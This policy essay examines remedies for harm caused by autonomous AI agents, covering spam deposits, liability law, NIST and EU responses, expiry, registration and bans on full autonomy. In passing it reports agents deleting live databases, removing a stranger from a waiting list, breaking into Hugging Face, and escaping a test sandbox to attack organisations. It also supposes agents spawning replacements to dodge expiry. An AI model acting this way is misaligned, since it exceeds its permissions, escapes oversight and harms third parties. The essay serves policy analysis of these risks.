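Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated it first from the spammer's finances and then from the number of hijacked computers that spammers could use to solve puzzles for free, and got similar answers. They compared these with a large internet provider's records and found that, at that difficulty, a significant number of honest senders could not have sent their usual amount of email.

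As a rough example, a spammer who earns $20 from every 2,000 emails makes one cent per email, so the puzzle has to cost at least a cent to solve to make spam unprofitable. If computing costs 4 cents an hour, that is 15 minutes of computing per email. A choir secretary would need 15 hours of computing to tell 60 members about a change of rehearsal time, while a spammer using hijacked computers would pay nothing.

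The idea works little better when agents write the emails. They already pay for computing whenever they write one, and iLands agents kept writing even though hardly anyone bought their services.

### Deposits

Unlike a puzzle, a deposit can separate welcome messages from unwelcome ones. Suppose a stranger's email comes with a $1 deposit that the recipient can keep if the message is a nuisance. If half of the people who receive spam keep the deposit, the spammer loses about $1,000 for every $20 sale, while the choir secretary loses nothing. Someone whose emails annoy one recipient in 20 loses at most 5 cents per email on average. For an iLands agent that sends one email a day and loses half its deposits, the daily cost would roughly triple, from 23 cents to 73 cents.

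People have long disliked small payments, partly because deciding whether each one is worth it is tiresome. An agent can decide within limits its owner has set, and payment systems for agents already exist. But deposits also create an opportunity for fraud. A swindler could advertise for quotes from gardeners, wait for thousands of gardeners' agents to reply, and keep all the deposits.

Refundable deposits work less well when judging a message takes a lot of time. If the curl project had asked for a $20 deposit and returned it only for real vulnerabilities, Anthropic's scanner would have lost $800 on its 45 reports. At four hours a report, curl's maintainers would have earned less than $5 an hour for reading them, and Anthropic would hardly have noticed the cost. A $200 deposit would come closer to paying for their time, but it could put off a student who has found a serious flaw but isn't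 sure about it. The problem is worse in courts, where a fee that discourages careless claims also keeps out people who cannot afford it.

Deposits therefore seem most promising for ordinary email and for bookings, where a person can judge quickly whether the sender wasted their time. Charging crawlers for each page is a related idea, but that money mainly funds the website.

### Who could be liable?

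The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list could blame the user who asked to move up, the company that operated the agent, the developer of its model, or the gym, whose software let one member remove another. For some victims, existing law is clear about who is liable, but it was not written with this case in mind.

The best-known decision about a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found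 that Air Canada had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its own software. But it does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who had relied on information from the company being sued. The person on the waiting list did not rely on anything the agent said and probably didn't know it existed. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

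The main American law on unwanted email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. It lets businesses email strangers without permission, but they must not disguise who they are, and they must include a postal address and a way to opt out. The law also covers people who have others send commercial email for them, so an agent's owner probably cannot escape liability by saying that the agent wrote the message.

But an opt-out applies to only one sender. A recipient can stop all of iLands' agents with one request if iLands counts as the sender, but may have to opt out thousands of times if each owner counts separately. The act also covers only commercial messages, not a made-up bug report or an agent's complaint about a news article. Most recipients can't sue under it, because enforcement belongs mainly to government agencies and internet providers.

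The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the fine does not compensate the victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for some kinds of damage, including the loss of personal files. They can't claim for a lost gym place, and a company can't use the directive to claim for a database that an agent has deleted.

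Even a victim who finds the right defendant may have trouble proving fault. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, argues that courts seldom hold people responsible for events they could not have foreseen. An owner who told an agent only to make some money may truthfully say that they never imagined what it would do. This defence should get weaker as accidents become well known. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, an owner would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen that an agent with full access to a database might delete it.

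Small losses are a separate problem. If a faulty update makes a million agents each cost a stranger $3, the total harm is $3 million, but nobody is likely to sue for $3. The victims could combine their claims in a group lawsuit if they knew that their losses had the same cause, but the company that updated the model may be the only one that knows.

### What NIST and the European Commission are doing

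American work on agents is mostly voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, supports industry standards, shared protocols and research on identifying agents. That month NIST also asked for comments on a possible demonstration project, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST published blog posts on agent identity in August and October. On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and is taking comments on it until 18 December.

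After the summer's accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST also worked with the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, on advice for companies that train and test powerful agents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access they need, restricting communication between them and preparing ways to shut them down quickly. It also advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.

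Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's advice leaves victims exposed. The advice tells developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outside reports, but none of its ten practices is about compensation, and developers can ignore all of them.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it is unclear whether its legal powers cover these accidents. They include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and attacks on three organisations by Claude, which Anthropic said had reached the internet during testing. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations,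 which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a simulated test and attacks a real company does not clearly fit either category. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the act may hardly apply to some of the most serious accidents so far.

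### Labels and expiry by default

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed broader rules in *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, a 2024 essay in *The Atlantic*. Agents would carry labels and would stop working after a while unless someone had arranged otherwise. The internet already limits data packets in a similar way. Each carries a number that every router lowers by one, and a router that lowers it to zero discards the packet, so a lost packet cannot circulate forever. An agent could likewise be limited to a fixed number of days or actions. Nobody would have to predict what the agent might do wrong, and most owners would at most have to renew their agents occasionally.

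A spammer can remove an agent's label and expiry date because the agent's owner controls the software. An agent with enough access to its computer might also start another agent to replace itself. Websites can enforce expiry when an agent needs a credential, but not when it only reads public pages or sends email. Labels and expiry dates would still help with agents that honest owners have forgotten, and there may be very many of those.

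### Registering agents

Hadfield would require agents that do business online to register, and anyone dealing with one to check its registration. Each agent would have a person or business legally responsible for it. Companies already have to give a name, an address and someone who can be sued, but in 2024 an agent could start trading without any of these. Registration would help most in cases like the waiting list, where the victim doesn't know whom to blame. Hadfield also suggests that the law may eventually need to let victims sue an agent itself, as they can sue a corporation, and require the agent to hold enough assets to pay damages.

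Some American officials want something similar for the government's own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs in August and said the government had no unified system for identifying agents across its departments, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The main difficulty is deciding what to register. Software can run in many copies at once, and an agent may start sub-agents that exist for less than a minute. Hadfield accepts that the question is hard but thinks the law can settle it, as it does for companies. Registering the principal or the operator instead of each agent would be much simpler, but it would still burden someone who runs a harmless agent at home. Criminals would not register, so the scheme depends on websites refusing unregistered agents.

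Agents' errors can be correlated, which makes it harder to cover the damage by requiring assets or insurance. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $1,000 of harm. The insurer expects to pay an average of $1 million a year. If the agents fail independently, it will pay close to that amount every year. If they all run on the same model and fail together, it will pay $1 billion in about one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. An insurer with a few million dollars in reserve could not cover that loss, and neither could the agents' owners if each had put aside only a few dollars.

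### A ban on full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out agents that can write and run new code beyond limits that people have set. Such agents are at the highest of the five levels of autonomy they describe, the only level they call fully autonomous. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, the model decides which tools to use, when and for how long, but people still decide which tools exist.

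Mitchell and colleagues argue that a developer can block a tool but cannot foresee everything new code might do, including getting around the developer's other safeguards. They reviewed the benefits and risks of agents and found no clear benefit that required the fifth level. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People prevented a disaster by comparing different warning systems. Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could lead to more capable AI that helps with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such AI should remain under some human control.

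A ban on fully autonomous agents would now affect products that many people use. Coding agents write and run programs, and OpenClaw can run any command on its user's computer. Whether these agents count as fully autonomous depends on how strictly their owners confine them, so a regulator would have to inspect each setup. The ban would also miss a good deal of harm, because an agent can send spam, hoard restaurant tables or remove someone from a waiting list with tools that people gave it. The case for a ban is strongest for agents that nobody can reliably confine.

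### Is existing law and security practice enough?

The best reason to doubt that agents need special rules is that many of the accidents had familiar causes. Agents deleted live databases because they had permission to change them. The gym's software didn't check whether one member should be able to remove another. NIST points out that shared passwords, long-lived credentials and excessive access have troubled security teams for decades, and that many of these problems already have solutions. Courts can also adapt old principles to new cases, as the Canadian tribunal did with negligence, so legislators don't have to guess how agents will work in five years.

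NIST describes existing standards as a foundation that will have to evolve, and notes that companies have little or no control over the identity of the agents their customers use. Security practice mainly protects an organisation from its own agents and from intruders. A hotel can follow all of NIST's advice and still lose a booking when a travel agency's agent cancels it by mistake, because the agent had permission to cancel it.
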